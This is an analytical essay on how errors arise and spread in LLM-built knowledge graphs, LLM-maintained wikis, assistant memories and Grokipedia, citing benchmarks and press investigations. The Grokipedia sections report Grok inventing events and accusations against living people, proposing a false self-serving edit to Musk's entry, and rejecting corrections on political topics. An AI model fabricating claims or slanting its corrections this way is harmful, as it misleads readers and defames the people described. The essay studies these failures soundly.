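### Average accuracy and rare serious errors

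Question answering appears to tolerate noise. Removing many triples barely changed accuracy, cleaner graphs raised other systems' scores by less than one point, and a system without relations did better than most systems that had them. A model can ignore irrelevant facts, and it often finds the same information in several places. A noisy graph may be good enough for someone who wants an overview of a large collection and will check important details.

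But these tests would be unlikely to detect rare errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each depending on one fact, and the system answers 70% correctly when the graph has no errors. If 1% of the facts are wrong, and a wrong fact always spoils the answer, the score falls to 69.3%. The margin of error for 1,000 questions is about three percentage points, so the scores would not reliably distinguish the two graphs. Average accuracy also gives every question the same weight, so a wrong release date for a film lowers the score as much as a wrong "no" to a question about whether two drugs interact dangerously.

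An average can also hide larger changes on individual subjects. Bai and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B facts from the Common Crawl graph and tested it on eight groups of exam-style questions. Average accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 72.7%, but accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.9% on law questions and fell from 66.7% to 64.0% on questions about global facts. Bai and colleagues do not trace this fall to wrong triples, and irrelevant ones could have caused it.

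A direct test would change a known share of triples in a correct graph, one type of error at a time, and record which answers change. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, but changed the documents used to build the graphs. For each question, they had GPT-4o-mini extract a small graph from five documents. In one experiment, some of the documents were irrelevant or did not contain the answer. In another, some contained false information.

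The unhelpful documents lowered accuracy only modestly. When their share rose from zero to 40%, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions that require several documents fell from 87% to 82% with the standard version of GraphRAG and from 82% to 80% with plain text. The graph made the model a little more sensitive to noise, but its answers were still slightly more accurate than with plain text.

False documents had a much larger effect. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini gave the correct answer.

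| Material given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 96% |
| False documents as plain text | 71% |
| Graph built from them, with the same instructions as for plain text | 11% |
| Graph, with GraphRAG's standard instructions | 8% |
| Graph, with instructions to use nothing else | 0% |
| Graph, with instructions to use the model's own knowledge as well | 35% |

The second and third rows used nearly the same instructions, including a warning that the documents might contain errors, so different instructions cannot explain the whole gap between text and graph. One possible reason is that a triple contains the false claim without the surrounding text that might have led the model to reject it. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, did badly with both, answering 9% of questions correctly from plain text and between 1% and 24% from the graphs.

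The size of the drop is doubtful. Amamou and colleagues also report that, with GraphRAG's standard instructions, the model noticed a factual error in 62% of cases and corrected 98% of the errors it noticed. Together, these rates should have given about 61% correct answers, not 8%, unless they scored the two measures on different outputs. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at noticing contradictions.

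The false triples in this experiment were extracted accurately from false documents. Extraction can also produce a false triple from a true document, for example by dropping a negation. A model given only the triple cannot distinguish the two cases, so an extraction error could do similar damage whenever an answer depends on it. In a large graph, correct triples from other documents might limit that damage, but the graphs in this experiment lacked that protection because each came from only five documents.

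GPT-4o-mini could answer correctly despite some of the false documents because it could already answer 96% of the questions without any documents. It would be able to answer almost no questions about a private archive that way. The program could reduce the risk of wrong answers by returning the original passage with every triple, so that the model, or a person who doubts the answer, can read that Anders did not invest.

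## Wikis and agent memories written by language models

Bai and colleagues built their graphs once and then searched them. Since April 2026, many people have instead used language models to keep wikis, with the model rewriting pages whenever a new document arrives. Assistants that keep notes about their users work in much the same way. In both cases the model reads its own earlier text before writing more, so NELL's feedback loop returns even though the model's weights stay fixed.

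### Karpathy's LLM wiki

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *LLM Wiki*, described the pattern in a short text on 4 April. His complaint about ordinary retrieval is that the model has to find and combine the same fragments for every question and keeps nothing afterwards. He proposes three layers:

- The raw sources are articles, papers and notes that the user has collected. The model reads them but never changes them.
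- The wiki is a folder of linked pages, such as summaries, pages on people or concepts, and comparisons. The model writes nearly all of it.
- The schema, unlike that of a knowledge graph, is a document of instructions for the model, for example on page layout and on how to handle a new source.

When the user adds a source, the model writes a summary page and revises perhaps 10 to 15 other pages. The model answers the user's questions from the wiki's pages, and the user can file a good answer as a new page. The model also checks the wiki from time to time for contradictions, outdated claims and missing links. Karpathy calls this check "linting".

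Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, whereas a model doesn't get bored and can change 15 files in one pass. He prefers to add sources one at a time, read the summaries and check the updates. But he says users can also add many sources at once with less supervision, which comes close to building the wiki autonomously.

The journalist Casey Newton, in *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, calls his wiki easily the most useful thing he tried this year for his desk work. Claude wrote the first pages from the archive of his newsletter, and a script now adds the news stories he saves each morning. After just over a month, the wiki had more than 1,440 pages. It saved him the most time on complicated stories that changed every few days, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He reread the story's page before writing or recording a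 podcast, but also opened the original sources in case the model had made something up. He finds that the wiki needs more or less constant maintenance.

A writer for the trade publication R&D World is less enthusiastic about a wiki of about 760 pages, which after a month had saved roughly as much time as it had taken and still required manual fact-checking. One commenter on Karpathy's text automates more, using scheduled scripts and a model to keep about 7,500 notes on a group of servers up to date without the owner's involvement. Many of these notes come from machine records, which are harder to misread than prose. None of these users reports how many sentences in their wiki are wrong.

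The pattern has some measured support. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a wiki at Tencent and tested it on questions about the works of five Chinese prose writers. On questions that required four or more documents, the wiki scored 55.4%, compared with 46.5% for HippoRAG 2, the best of the other systems. On questions about a single document, HippoRAG 2 did slightly better, scoring 78.3% to the wiki's 76.0%. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the wiki's condensed pages, which sometimes leave out small details.

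Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, make an economic case for saving answers in a wiki. Answering four questions took 47,000 tokens with their wiki and 13,600 with plain RAG, but the wiki gained a summary page and five facts. They compare the extra tokens to mortgage payments, which buy an asset, and plain RAG to rent. They measured token use and speed but not whether the new page was correct, and a false fact would last in the wiki as long as a true one.

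### How a misread sentence spreads

Suppose a language model turns the Norvik archive into a wiki, and a newspaper article in the archive contains the invented sentence in the first row below. The model drops the sentence's condition, and later pages build on the altered claim.

| Place | Text | What the model read before writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | "The board will consider selling Halden Optics if orders do not recover by June." | |
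| Summary page | The board plans to sell Halden Optics. | The article |
| Topic page on Halden Optics | Norvik Instruments is selling the company. | The summary page |
| Answer to a question about Norvik's future | After the sale of Halden Optics, Norvik will no longer own a lens maker. | The topic page |
| New page filed from the answer | Norvik is leaving the lens business. | The answer |

A check for contradictions finds nothing when all the pages repeat the same error. The blog essay *The Wiki That Thinks* gives the example of a false claim about SHA-256, a cryptographic function, that ends up on four pages citing each other. A reader might take the four pages as strong support, although they all come from one misreading.

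The missing condition can also prevent a later correction. Suppose the next article reports that Halden's orders recovered in May. A model can infer from the original sentence that a sale is now unlikely, but it can't infer this from "Norvik is selling the company" alone, since a company with plenty of orders can also be for sale.

A link to the newspaper sentence would let a person or program stop the error at any of these steps. The link has to lead to the article, because a link to the summary page would appear to confirm the error. A filed answer should therefore keep the links to the original sources, and the model should not count the answer as additional evidence.

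A link to a source helps catch errors only if someone follows it and compares the two texts. The wiki at R&D World requires a citation for every factual sentence, and scripts reject pages that break the rules. A simple script can detect a missing citation, but a reader or another model has to judge whether the cited text supports the sentence.

One commenter on Karpathy's text asks how to stop invented claims from slowly becoming "ground truth", and suggests either adding new text without rewriting the old or tying each claim to a quotation. Another commenter's system stops when a new source seriously contradicts an existing page, and waits for the user to resolve the conflict. To save money, its regular check covers only recently changed pages and their neighbours, so it can miss a contradiction between two old pages. The user runs a full check after adding many sources. Neither check would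 find the Halden error, because it contradicts nothing in the wiki.

### Assistants that keep notes on their users

An assistant with memory stores facts from conversations and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. ChatGPT has had this feature since 2024 (Miteski, 2026, *Memory as Metabolism*).

Errors can circulate in an agent's memory as they do in a wiki. Suppose a user says in March, "I might move to Bergen if I get the job", and the system stores "The user is moving to Bergen". In June, the assistant recommends a restaurant "near your new home in Bergen". The user ignores the remark, and the system stores "The user lives in Bergen". If the first entry had included the date and the user's own words, it could have shown the model that the move was only a possibility.

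In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) separately tested how well memory systems store facts, update them and answer questions. They invented 20 users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over the years, and generated long conversations between these users and an assistant. The shorter of the test's two versions contains about 15,000 facts to store and 3,467 questions. After each conversation, they compared the system's entries with a list of facts it should have added or changed, and asked any questions due at that point. GPT-4o wrote the answers and graded the results.

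| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of entries | Correct updates | Missed updates | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 37% | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47% | 52% | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 62% | 25% | 75% | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 82% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
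| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 74% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 94% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

Most systems stored less than half of the facts, though they stored a larger share of the important ones. Entries that matched a fact on the list were 86–92% accurate. The low overall accuracy came mostly from extra entries that matched nothing on the list. The published figures imply that only about 14% of these were accurate for Mem0 and MemOS.

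In these conversations, the assistant also mentioned false details that the user never confirmed, like the restaurant near the new home. MemOS stored the most true facts, but it also stored 55% of these false details. Memobase stored 19% of them, but only 15% of the true facts.

Nearly all failures in updating stored facts were omissions, and at most 1.2% of the updates were wrong. Chen, Niu and colleagues do not count this low error rate as a strength, because few facts reached the update step. If a system never stored a user's old job, it has nothing to change when the user gets a new one.

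No system answered more than 67% of the questions correctly. Zep made three times as many correct updates as Supermemory but gave only slightly more correct answers. Many questions probably did not depend on a fact that had changed.

In a second version of the test, the researchers added irrelevant conversations until each user's history reached about a million tokens. The share of facts that Mem0 stored fell from 43% to 3%, and its correct answers fell from 53% to 28%. MemOS stored slightly more true facts than in the first version, but it also stored 71% of the false details. Six of the nine authors work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so its first place needs independent confirmation. Their affiliation gives less reason to doubt the low scores across the group, because even MemOS failed on a third of the questions.

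### Errors in writing and errors in reading

*EvoWiki* (Chen, Wang and Que, 2026) studied a wiki that tracks decisions across business meetings. When a later meeting changes a decision, the program marks the old version as overturned, records when it stopped being valid, and adds the new version. Each version keeps a reference to the meeting and passage it came from. The model that answers questions reads the whole wiki but never the meeting records.

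In one test project, the main risk to a product launch changed from a delayed security certificate to a shortage of support staff, and then to a contract that might slip. EvoWiki gave the contract as the current risk. A version of GraphRAG and a model that read all the meetings both gave the staff shortage, and plain RAG gave the delayed certificate.

EvoWiki averaged 60.1% across six sets of questions, compared with 50.4% for the best rival. Its score fell to 51.5% when the researchers left all versions of the facts in the wiki without marking any as overturned, so the marking accounted for most of its advantage. But on the English version of the researchers' own simulated meetings, a model that read all the original records scored 65.9%, close to EvoWiki's 68.8%. For a short series of meetings, a user could skip the wiki and lose little accuracy.

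The researchers also traced 212 of EvoWiki's errors to their causes. The numbers below follow from their percentages.

| Stage | Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Fact left out | 58 | 27.4% |
| Writing | Old fact not properly replaced | 32 | 15.1% |
| Writing | Fact distorted | 25 | 11.8% |
| Reading | Outdated version used | 28 | 13.2% |
| Reading | Incomplete answer | 27 | 12.7% |
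| Reading | Invented content | 18 | 8.5% |
| Reading | Other | 24 | 11.3% |

Writing the wiki caused 115 errors (54%) and reading it caused 97 (46%). Omission was the most common type, with 58 errors, but failures to replace an old fact and answers from an outdated version together made up 60. A better answering model could avoid at most the 97 reading errors. Avoiding the other 115 would require writing the wiki better or going back to the meeting records, which the answering model cannot open.

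### Outdated facts

An outdated fact was once correct, so it will pass a check against its source. Ordinary memory tests often miss outdated facts too, because they check whether an answer contains the right information and ignore any outdated information beside it.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, created a benchmark called Memora that subtracts points for outdated information. Suppose a good answer must include three current preferences and leave out one that the user has dropped. An answer with all four would get full marks in an ordinary test. Memora calculates the score as follows:

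score = share of current facts included − weight × share of outdated facts included

The weight is the share of checked facts that are outdated, here 1/4. The answer therefore scores 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. Scores cannot fall below zero.

Memora simulates ten users over a week, a month and a quarter, during which facts are added, changed or deleted an average of 103, 374 and 1,171 times respectively. The researchers tested six memory systems, which all used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. On average, the systems lost 12% of their points for using outdated information after a week and 29% after a quarter. Their scores before this deduction also fell by about 30%, so they recalled less current information as well as relying more on outdated information.

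Uddin and colleagues examined 75 errors by hand, 25 from the best memory system for each type of task. Of the 25 bad recommendations, 16 came from outdated memories. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent recommended a historical biography. Retrieving only some of the necessary facts caused 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors. The samples are small, but they suggest that outdated facts do the most harm when an assistant gives advice, where the user may never learn that a recommendation relied on an old preference.

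Deleting or overwriting old facts creates a different problem, because the memory can lose information it needs to answer questions about the past. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory that uses provenance to mark outdated entries as invalid but keeps them on record. It made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best competing system. The whole difference came from questions with an outdated assumption, such as asking for the best route to an office the user has left. A version in which the model rewrote its entries was just as good at catching entries that new information had directly made outdated, but it answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, mostly because it had lost the earlier values.

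### The Error Book and checks against sources

Ming and colleagues' wiki has a feature called the Error Book, which turns recurring mistakes into rules for later writing. It works in five steps:

1. After each batch of documents, code checks for structural errors such as links to missing pages, and a language model looks for unsupported facts and contradictions between pages.
2. The system looks for the cause of each error. For example, the model may have assumed that a page existed without checking the index.
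3. It writes a rule against the error, for example that a page may describe a person or thing only in ways that the cited digest of the source bears out.
4. It adds all active rules to the model's instructions for the next batch.
5. From time to time it checks the affected pages again, and it retires the rule if the error has disappeared.

The system also repairs the pages it finds faulty. Ming and colleagues tested the Error Book by switching off both the rules and the repairs. The F1 score for the answers fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points on three sets of questions, for example from 0.739 to 0.699. They did not measure how many sentences on the pages were correct with and without the Error Book.

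Better links could account for much of the gain. Links to missing pages made up 29–64% of the errors found, and badly formed references made up another 19–29%. Unsupported facts and contradictions together made up only 8–20%, but their true share is probably higher because they are harder to detect and the system looks for contradictions only in a sample of pages.

The rule in step 3 also misses errors in the digests, which are shortened versions of source paragraphs. The system counts a fact as unsupported if the digest doesn't contain it, so a topic page with the false claim that the board plans to sell Halden Optics would pass if the digest contained the same error. The system could check against the full articles, which the wiki also stores, but it would have to read more text.

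*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) provides some evidence that access to the original record helps agents that store lessons from earlier tasks. A system called WikiTrace links each lesson to the record of the task it came from, so an agent can look up missing details and judge whether the advice applies. On five benchmarks, agents with these links did better than agents given only the same lessons, and the lessons caused fewer failures on tasks the agents could otherwise do. The study measured task success, so it does not show how many false facts such links would remove from a wiki. Chen, Wang and Que list checks of selected sources as future work for EvoWiki.

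### Accuracy after many rewrites

Wikis need regular rewriting. Newton's page on Meta has grown to more than 12,000 words, and he says long pages have to be shortened. Each rewrite can lose a condition. If the chance of that is 2% each time, independent of other rewrites, and the model never goes back to the source, a condition survives 10 rewrites 82% of the time and 50 rewrites 36% of the time.

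*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored memories through several rounds of rewriting. Two kinds of error increased substantially: errors in the time of an event, and errors in whether it was planned, uncertain or had already happened, as with Halden Optics. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not be the only cause of the increase.

In a separate experiment, the same study replaced a correct memory with a distorted one without changing anything else in the model's input. Failures rose by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a memory that the question required raised failures by 93 to nearly 100 points. The models rarely made up for a bad entry, although a real system might retrieve other entries that contradict it.

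*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) covers the longest series of updates. GPT-5.4 worked through a stream of ARC-AGI tasks (abstract visual puzzles) and had to update its written lessons after each one. The table shows how its accuracy after 400 updates varied with what it could do with its notes.

| Permitted changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite entries | 43.2% |
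| Add entries, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |

The study calls rewriting the most damaging single step. A ban on rewriting alone raised accuracy by 20.8 points (first row to third). But hiding the earlier entries raised it by 20.0 points (second row to fourth), so leaving them visible seems about as harmful as rewriting. The entries were lessons about solving puzzles, which a model can easily make too general. A plain fact, such as a founding date, may survive rewriting better.

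Rewriting can also be useful. In an experiment with only three histories in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent recalled 14% of the tested information when it left its text memory unchanged and 76% when it rewrote the memory. Deliberately corrupting 5% of the details made no difference to recall, but corrupting 40% reduced it to 60%. Banning all rewriting would therefore be too simple a remedy, and it would leave a user like Newton with pages too long to read.

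None of these studies measures the share of a wiki's sentences that are correct after 10, 100 and 1,000 new sources, which is what its owner would most want to know. HaluMem compares entries with a list after every conversation but adds the results up over the whole history. Memora covers over a thousand changes but grades only the answers. EvoWiki's simulated projects average only five meetings each. A simple study could have people check 200 random sentences from a growing wiki against the original sources at each stage.

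### Entrenchment

Miteski argues that such wikis become rigid. As more pages come to depend on a claim, the system becomes less likely to revise it and more likely to dismiss new evidence against it. He compares this to the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers defend an established theory until too many contrary findings accumulate. The model compares each new document with the established page separately, so it may set aside ten contrary reports one at a time without considering them together.

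Miteski states that he has no results from an implementation to support this argument. The closest evidence is the 20-point gain from hiding earlier entries, which suggests that existing notes can distort new ones. Wen and Ku also cite a 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored record, the more closely an agent's output follows that record. But neither result shows that a claim gets harder to correct as it becomes better established. Memora's outdated recommendations don't show this either, because an agent may have failed to retrieve the newer preference.

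A direct test would put the same false claim into two wikis, on one page in the first and on twenty linked pages in the second, then add the same article with the correct information to both. If the model corrected the claim less often in the second wiki, that would be evidence of entrenchment. The test would also have to check whether the model had corrected some of the twenty pages and missed others, which would be an ordinary failure to update.

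Miteski proposes two defences. New entries would first wait in a buffer, where the system would compare them with each other as well as with the wiki, so that three reports that contradict an established page can support one another. The system would also occasionally hide its most influential entries and rerun old questions without them, archiving an entry if the answers improved in its absence. The first defence can fail when reports share a source, because three articles that copied the same mistake would also support one another. The second requires a way to tell which answers are better, and Miteski's criteria include whether the user finds them useful. A user who already believes that Norvik is selling Halden Optics might well prefer a wrong answer that confirms this belief.

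## Grokipedia and the chatbots that cite it

Grokipedia is a public encyclopedia that the language model Grok writes and maintains. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 the company claimed more than six million on the site's front page. Chatbots from other companies cite Grokipedia, so its errors can reach people who have never opened the site. Newton, by contrast, is the main reader of his wiki and can correct a page as soon as he notices a mistake.

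Grokipedia consists of prose articles, so it is more a test of publishing unreviewed text than of extracting triples. Its errors are still familiar ones, including false merges and reversed relations.

### How Grok writes and corrects articles

According to Musk, Grok went through the million most popular Wikipedia articles, changed or deleted parts of them, and added material from elsewhere on the web. Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, notes that xAI has not explained how the system works or published its guidelines for reviewing corrections. Outsiders can therefore judge the method only by its results.

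Much of Grokipedia's early text came straight from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared almost all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that 56% of its articles were derived from Wikipedia and carried Wikipedia's licence. These articles were on average 90% similar to the originals. Their accuracy is mostly due to Wikipedia's volunteers, so it is weak evidence of what Grok can do unaided. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) observes that later versions seem to rely less on Wikipedia's wording.

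Even a small addition can introduce an error. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist matched Wikipedia's except for one new line, which said her father died in 2021 but cited an article from 2017.

Readers can't edit Grokipedia articles themselves, but they can highlight a passage and propose a change with sources, and Grok accepts or rejects the change. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that in the first few months, Grok decided on half of all suggestions within about three minutes.

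Grok also proposes changes itself, and by early 2026 it was making more than three quarters of all suggestions, according to Columbia University's Tow Center in *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, 2026). It accepted two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. The similar rates suggest that Grok doesn't favour its own proposals, but they don't show whether the accepted changes were correct. In one case, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although files released the day before had mentioned him several times.

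### Factual errors

The comparison with Wikipedia measured copying and citations, so it gives no estimate of how many statements are false. Journalists and the subjects of articles have found many errors, but mostly in articles they chose themselves.

The German broadcaster NDR found several fabrications in Grokipedia articles, according to a summary by the technology site Hardwareluxx. An article on the fourth tier of English football described play-offs that never existed, and others contained invented baseball games and false statements about US elections. NDR also examined 500 articles connected with Germany, but only for the sources they cited. Its investigation therefore shows that Grokipedia contains invented events, but not how common they are.

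Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked Grokipedia's article about himself. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or one every 175 words. Only seven seemed to be details Grok had made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. Wikipedia's article about him has 700 words and no errors. It would have four at Grokipedia's rate, so its shorter length does not fully explain the difference.

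A second article merges Adair with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. It describes 19 years in the minor leagues and a brief spell managing the Chicago White Sox, followed by a degree from Arizona State University and a Pulitzer Prize. Wikipedia has separate articles on the two men, and Grokipedia borrowed from both. As with other false merges, checking each sentence against its source would not reveal the mistake.

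Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from the site. Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and it adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks. He complains that his Wikipedia article dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. An editor could use what Grok finds as leads and check each one before publishing, which would keep much of the benefit without the 32 errors.

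His article is probably worse than average. It is eight times as long as Wikipedia's version, whereas *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) found that Grokipedia's pages were only 13% longer in a sample of 100,000 pairs. Grok has more chances to make mistakes when it expands a page eightfold than when it copies one.

In *Grokipedia*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several inaccuracies in the first version of his own entry to unreliable material online. He says Grok lacks the judgment to doubt a source, particularly when sources conflict.

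An article can also be mostly right and still contain a serious mistake. IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* reports that the video creator Nuseir Yassin estimated that 95% of a 10,000-word article about him was accurate. The article about Yassin said he had divorced, but he has never married.

### An invented accusation and its removal

A false claim about Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, shows what it can take to correct an error. In August 2020, the former FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith pleaded guilty to a false-statement charge for altering an email. Andrew McCarthy wrote about the case in the conservative magazine National Review, and Savage pointed out factual mistakes in his account. McCarthy conceded the main one and said he was correcting it.

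Grokipedia reversed the roles of Savage and McCarthy, claiming that Savage had written an article on 30 July and that McCarthy had published one a few days later accusing him of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) explains that neither article existed. A footnote led to the piece in which McCarthy admitted his own mistake, so anyone who opened it could have seen that the story was wrong.

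An experienced Wikipedia editor, who uses the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, then offered to test the correction system. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, describes her two attempts:

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Read Savage's blog post and correct the errors it lists | Remove the claim about selective quotation |
| Evidence | The blog post | The blog post and a Justice Department press release |
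| Grok's view of the blog post | Self-published and possibly biased | Reliable, because it came from the article's subject |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted |

The press release was decisive because it dated the plea agreement to 19 August. Nobody could have quoted from the agreement in July, so the claim could not be true as written. Savage himself later persuaded Grok to correct or delete most of the other false claims.

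Grok's first refusal followed a sensible rule, since an encyclopedia that accepted everyone's account of themselves would be easy to manipulate. But the rule also makes invented events hard to remove, because no independent source is likely to report that something never happened. If Grok had dated the imaginary article to 25 August, the press release would not have helped. A claim with no date, such as Maria Lindqvist's invented studies at the University of Bergen, would be even harder to disprove.

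The remedy is to require evidence for keeping a claim instead of evidence for deleting it. Grok could have opened the footnote, found no accusation against Savage and removed the sentence on the first request. This rule requires a link from every claim to its source, and it would also remove some true statements that have poor references. That seems acceptable for accusations against living people.

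### Slant and choice of sources

An encyclopedia can mislead readers through the facts it selects and the sources it relies on, even if every statement in it is true. Critics often list this kind of slant together with factual errors, but the evidence for it is different.

Renée DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites a count by Alexios Mantzarlis for the publication Indicator. In that count, 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", compared with 53% on Wikipedia. Nearly 22% cited a site on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 2% on Wikipedia.

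Grokipedia may have a larger share of pages with an unreliable source partly because it cites more sources. *What did Elon change?* reports that it cites twice as many as Wikipedia. If this also holds for controversial pages, and each citation is equally likely to be unreliable on both sites, doubling the citations would cut the share of pages with no unreliable source from Wikipedia's 47% to about 22% (0.47 × 0.47 = 0.22). The other 78% would have at least one, which is close to Grokipedia's actual 85.3%. The same calculation raises the share of pages with a blacklisted source only from 2% to 4%, so Grokipedia's actual 22% suggests a real difference in the choice of sources.

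Both counts rely on the judgment of Wikipedia's editors, which Musk rejects as biased. A source with a low rating can also be right about a particular fact. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, found that 23 of the 98 citations on his Grokipedia page led to his own website, compared with three of 29 on his Wikipedia page. His website may well be accurate about his career, but is a poor source for assessing his work.

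Bias seems harder to correct than made-up content. NDR found that Grok sometimes removed made-up content quickly but rejected many additions on sensitive political and scientific subjects, dismissing established media as "mainstream". One article had presented the flat-Earth theory partly as a real scientific position.

Slant may also cause factual errors. Savage thinks Grok was instructed to include conservative criticism and invented some when it found too little. The basic facts in his Grokipedia biography were accurate, but errors clustered in passages about controversy and bias. For example, Grokipedia cited a blog post by the law professor Charlie Dunlap as evidence that Savage favoured the Obama administration. Dunlap had called Savage's book a polemic because it contained little about military lawyers, but he had not accused Savage of favouring Obama. Savage's explanation is a guess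 from one article, and it can't explain errors such as invented football matches. Still, it suggests that a reviewer with little time should start with the sections on controversies.

### From Grokipedia into chatbot answers

Chatbots often search the web before answering and cite the pages they used. The search-marketing company Ahrefs tested how often they cited Grokipedia, and Robert Hart reported its figures in *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* (The Verge, January 2026).

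| Product | Prompts | Responses that cited Grokipedia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.6 million | 263,000 | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 9.5 million | 8,600 | 0.09% |
| Copilot | 14 million | 7,700 | 0.06% |
| Google AI Overviews | 120 million | 567 | 0.0005% |
| Perplexity | 14 million | 2 | 0.00001% |

English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million of the ChatGPT responses, or 21%, about 11 times as many as Grokipedia. Law's March article for Ahrefs reports 24.9 million citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia, about 70 times as many. The March figures cover several AI products, including Google's AI Overviews, which often cites Wikipedia and hardly ever Grokipedia, so the higher ratio doesn't show that Grokipedia declined relative to Wikipedia.

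The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Another company, Profound, put Grokipedia's daily share of ChatGPT's citations at only 0.01–0.02%. If each response in the Ahrefs test cited ten sources, Grokipedia's share there would be about 0.19%, still roughly 10 to 20 times Profound's figure. The 1.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see the site.

A citation count also does not measure how many false claims reached users. The cited page may be an accurate copy of Wikipedia, and even if it contains errors, the chatbot's answer may not repeat them. The count leaves out claims from Grokipedia that reached the chatbot through its training data or through another website that had copied them.

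If each of the 263,000 responses took one fact from Grokipedia and 5% of those facts were wrong, about 13,000 responses would have contained a false claim. At an error rate of 1%, the number would be about 2,600. Both rates are assumptions, and a better estimate would require comparing a random sample of the responses with the cited pages and with independent sources.

A more direct study would follow particular errors. Researchers could collect 100 false claims from Grokipedia, ask several chatbots about each one without mentioning the site, and repeat the questions at intervals after Grok corrected the articles. They would also need to ask about false claims that Grokipedia never published, to find out how often chatbots make such mistakes anyway.

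Stan Ventures' *ChatGPT Is Citing Musk’s Grokipedia in Some Responses* reports that the Guardian asked ChatGPT more than a dozen questions and found nine citations of Grokipedia, mostly on obscure topics. Adair considers obscure details one of Grok's strengths, but the pattern is somewhat concerning because these are the details on which a chatbot is least likely to find a second source that contradicts Grokipedia.

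Chatbots also differ in how prominently they use the site. Jim Yu of the analytics company BrightEdge told Hart that AI Overviews usually cites Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and displays them so that users can judge their reliability. Readers who follow the link find an article labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Adair saw this label on both articles about him.

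### Five months without updates

Savage's timing was lucky, because Grok stopped deciding on suggestions around 24 April 2026. xAI did not announce the change. DiResta and Robertson discovered it when they noticed some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks.

They first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a simple fact, that Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, but nothing happened. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. To check whether Grok was still changing articles outside the public queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. None of the main texts had changed.

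By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting on the examined pages. New ones were arriving at an average of 216 a week, which would add up to only about 3,200 since the freeze. Most of the backlog must therefore predate the freeze, unless the two figures cover different pages. Before April, Grok had accepted 76.5% of factual suggestions. At that rate, it would have added nearly 10,000 of the waiting changes to the articles, though some of them would have been wrong.

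The log of earlier suggestions had also become an unreliable record of which errors Grok had corrected. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted changes now appear as rejected, although the text seems to include them.

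According to Adair, updates resumed in late September, but articles were still often out of date in November. So for five months, people who found a false accusation in their entry had no working way to remove it through the site. The articles stayed online throughout, and the web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits in June.

An abandoned knowledge base becomes less accurate as its facts go out of date, and even a chatbot that quotes it correctly will repeat those outdated facts. Each page should show when a person or program last checked it, and a chatbot should look for newer sources when that date is old. A notice that updates have stopped would also help, but a company that has lost interest in a project may not post one.

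### Why copies outlast a correction

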